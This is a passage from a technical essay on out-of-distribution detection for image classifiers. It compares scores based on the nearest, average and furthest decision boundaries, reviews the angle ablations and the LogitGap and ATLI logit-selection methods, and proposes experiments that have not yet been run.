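One hypothesis is that the nearest boundary often separates two look-alike classes. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and an ordinary photograph of one breed may lie close to the boundary with another. Suppose the head assigns each feature to the nearest class mean, so that each boundary lies halfway between two means. Similar breeds have means that are close together, so even a typical photograph, with a feature exactly at its class mean, is close to the boundary.

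Ambiguous images cause trouble even when all the classes are equally far apart. Take a fully collapsed network with a thousand classes and the training mean at the origin. The table gives boundary distances divided by the deviation:

| Feature | Nearest | Average | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image, on its class mean | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Familiar image, halfway between two class means | 0 | 0.500 | 0.501 |
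| Unfamiliar image | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.354 |

The unfamiliar feature here is 60° from the predicted class's weight vector, and the rest of it lies in directions that the head ignores. Scoring by the nearest boundary ranks the ambiguous familiar image below the unfamiliar one, while scoring by the average or furthest boundary ranks both familiar images above it. An image can be hard to label and still belong to a known class, and the nearest-boundary score cannot be used to distinguish such ambiguity from unfamiliarity.

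The ablation on angles gives the look-alike hypothesis some support. Using the smallest angle instead of the average lowers AUROC by 11.5 points on ImageNet and 2.4 on CIFAR-10, as one would expect if a thousand classes include more look-alikes than ten. The FPR95 results fit the hypothesis less well. Using the smallest angle results in 2.7 times as many accepted OOD images on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 times as many on ImageNet, so the problem doesn't require many classes.

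*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* reports that fDBD does much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 with the same network architecture, and attributes this to poorer separation between classes. But the result is weak evidence about boundaries in particular, because more classes can make detection harder for other scores too. A more direct test would leave out the few classes most similar to the predicted one and check whether the distance to the nearest remaining boundary detects OOD images better.

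### Why the furthest boundary might do well

The collapsed network doesn't explain why the largest angle works better than the average, since the two are almost equal there. Demirel and colleagues suggest that the largest angle captures confidence about the least likely class. It usually does, although the class with the furthest boundary may not have the lowest logit.

The suggestion may still be broadly right. A photograph of a dog contains strong evidence that it doesn't show a fire engine, while an unfamiliar object may provide little evidence for or against any class. The largest angle would reflect that strong evidence, but an average would dilute it with the smaller angles for all the other dog breeds.

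The largest angle may also do well because it reflects how widely an image's angles vary. If the angles were independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest of nine would typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of 999 about 3.2. If familiar images have more widely spread angles, the maximum would reflect this, and more strongly on ImageNet. That would fit the larger gain there, although a real image's angles are not independent. *MahaVar* (2026) uses spread directly, basing its score on the variance of an image's Mahalanobis distances to the classes. Comparing the average angle, the spread and the largest angle on the same images would show whether the maximum adds information beyond the other two.

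Under either explanation, the advantage should shrink on near-OOD images. A dog breed missing from the training classes looks as unlike a fire engine as a known breed does, so the furthest boundary may be equally far away for both. Neither ablation included SSB-hard or NINCO, the standard near-OOD sets for ImageNet.

### How one class can decide the maximum

A maximum uses only one rival, which can mislead in two ways. The first occurs even with a symmetric head. With the weight vectors (2, 0), (−1, √3) and (−1, −√3), fDBD gives the feature (3, 0) a higher score than (3, 1), which points less directly towards its class. But (3, 1) is further from the boundary with one rival, so its largest ratio is 0.980, compared with 0.866 for (3, 0).

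An unusual weight vector or bias can do more damage. Add a fourth class to the original three-class example, with weight vector (0, 0) and bias −20, and keep the training mean at the origin. The network can never predict this class, yet its boundary is 13 units from both (3, 2) and (3, −1), and it supplies the largest angle for each:

| Feature | ORA, three classes | ORA, four classes |
|---|---|---|
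| (3, 2) | 74.7° | 135.0° |
| (3, −1) | 63.4° | 155.9° |

A class that does not affect any prediction has reversed the order of the two features. That class would normally have little influence on an average over the 999 ImageNet classes other than the predicted one.

ORA's good results suggest that such extreme cases are not a common problem in practice. Counting how often each class supplies the maximum would still be useful, since a few classes might determine most of the scores. Averaging the ten largest angles would be a simple safeguard and would also show whether the benefit comes from distant classes in general or from the most distant one.

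### Choosing among the logits

Two recent methods aim to select the most useful rivals, but they use logits instead of distances. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them, LogitGap, which is the average gap between the highest logit and the others in the top N. LogitGap resembles Liu and Qin's average over the k nearest boundaries, but does not divide by the lengths of the weight differences or by the deviation.

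Liang, Hou and colleagues used a CLIP model with a 100-class subset of ImageNet and found that FPR95 was fairly stable when N was between 20% and 50% of the classes, but got worse when N was very small or very large. They conclude that the logits of the least likely classes overlap heavily for ID and OOD images and mostly add noise. On the full ImageNet, setting N to 20% of the classes gave an average AUROC of 79.23%, compared with 76.96% for the maximum logit.

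Like the boundary ablations, these results suggest that the closest rivals aren't enough, but they conflict with the idea that the furthest rival is the most informative. The conflict may come from the missing divisions, CLIP or the choice of OOD sets. With ten classes, the 20% rule would set N to 2 and, oddly, leave only the gap to the second-highest logit, which is the nearest-rival margin that predicts errors well.

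In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) sorted each image's logits and measured how well each rank alone separates ID from OOD images. In two ImageNet networks, with iNaturalist as the OOD set, the ID and OOD distributions of the second-highest logit overlapped heavily, while the 190th and 900th logits separated the images about as well as the highest. The 350th worked well in a ResNet-50d but not in EVA, so usefulness doesn't simply increase with rank.

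The gap between the top two logits can still be useful when the second logit overlaps heavily, because the gap includes the highest logit. But subtracting the second logit may add more noise than information.

The direction of the effect also varied by network. When Shijo and colleagues combined the highest logit with all the others, subtracting the others worked better on ResNet-50d, while adding them worked better on MobileNetV3. A boundary distance always subtracts the rival class's logit, so this is a reason to expect its results to differ between networks.

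Shijo and colleagues' detector, ATLI, uses artificial OOD examples to choose 10% of the ranks for each network and to decide whether to add or subtract each one. Across six networks and six OOD sets, its average AUROC was 86.86%, compared with 81.89% for the maximum logit alone. Using ranks 10 to 80 on every network did almost as well, at 86.75%. That version skips the eight closest rivals, which fits the look-alike hypothesis, but it also skips the most distant ones. That 86.75% may be slightly optimistic, because they picked the range after seeing which ranks did well on iNaturalist, one of the test sets.

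### The missing experiment

Nobody in this line of work has reported results for fDBD with the largest ratio instead of the average, or results across many networks for ORA with the average angle. Both are easy to compute from numbers the detectors already produce. Running them on the nine ImageNet networks, including the near-OOD sets, would separate the effect of the choice of boundary from the effect of using a ratio or an angle.

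If a version of fDBD that used the largest ratio matched ORA, that would confirm that taking the maximum accounts for the improvement. If it did much worse, dividing by sin α would matter, at least for the furthest boundary. If the average angle beat fDBD on some of the other networks, the near-identical results on the two contrastive networks would not be representative of the rest.
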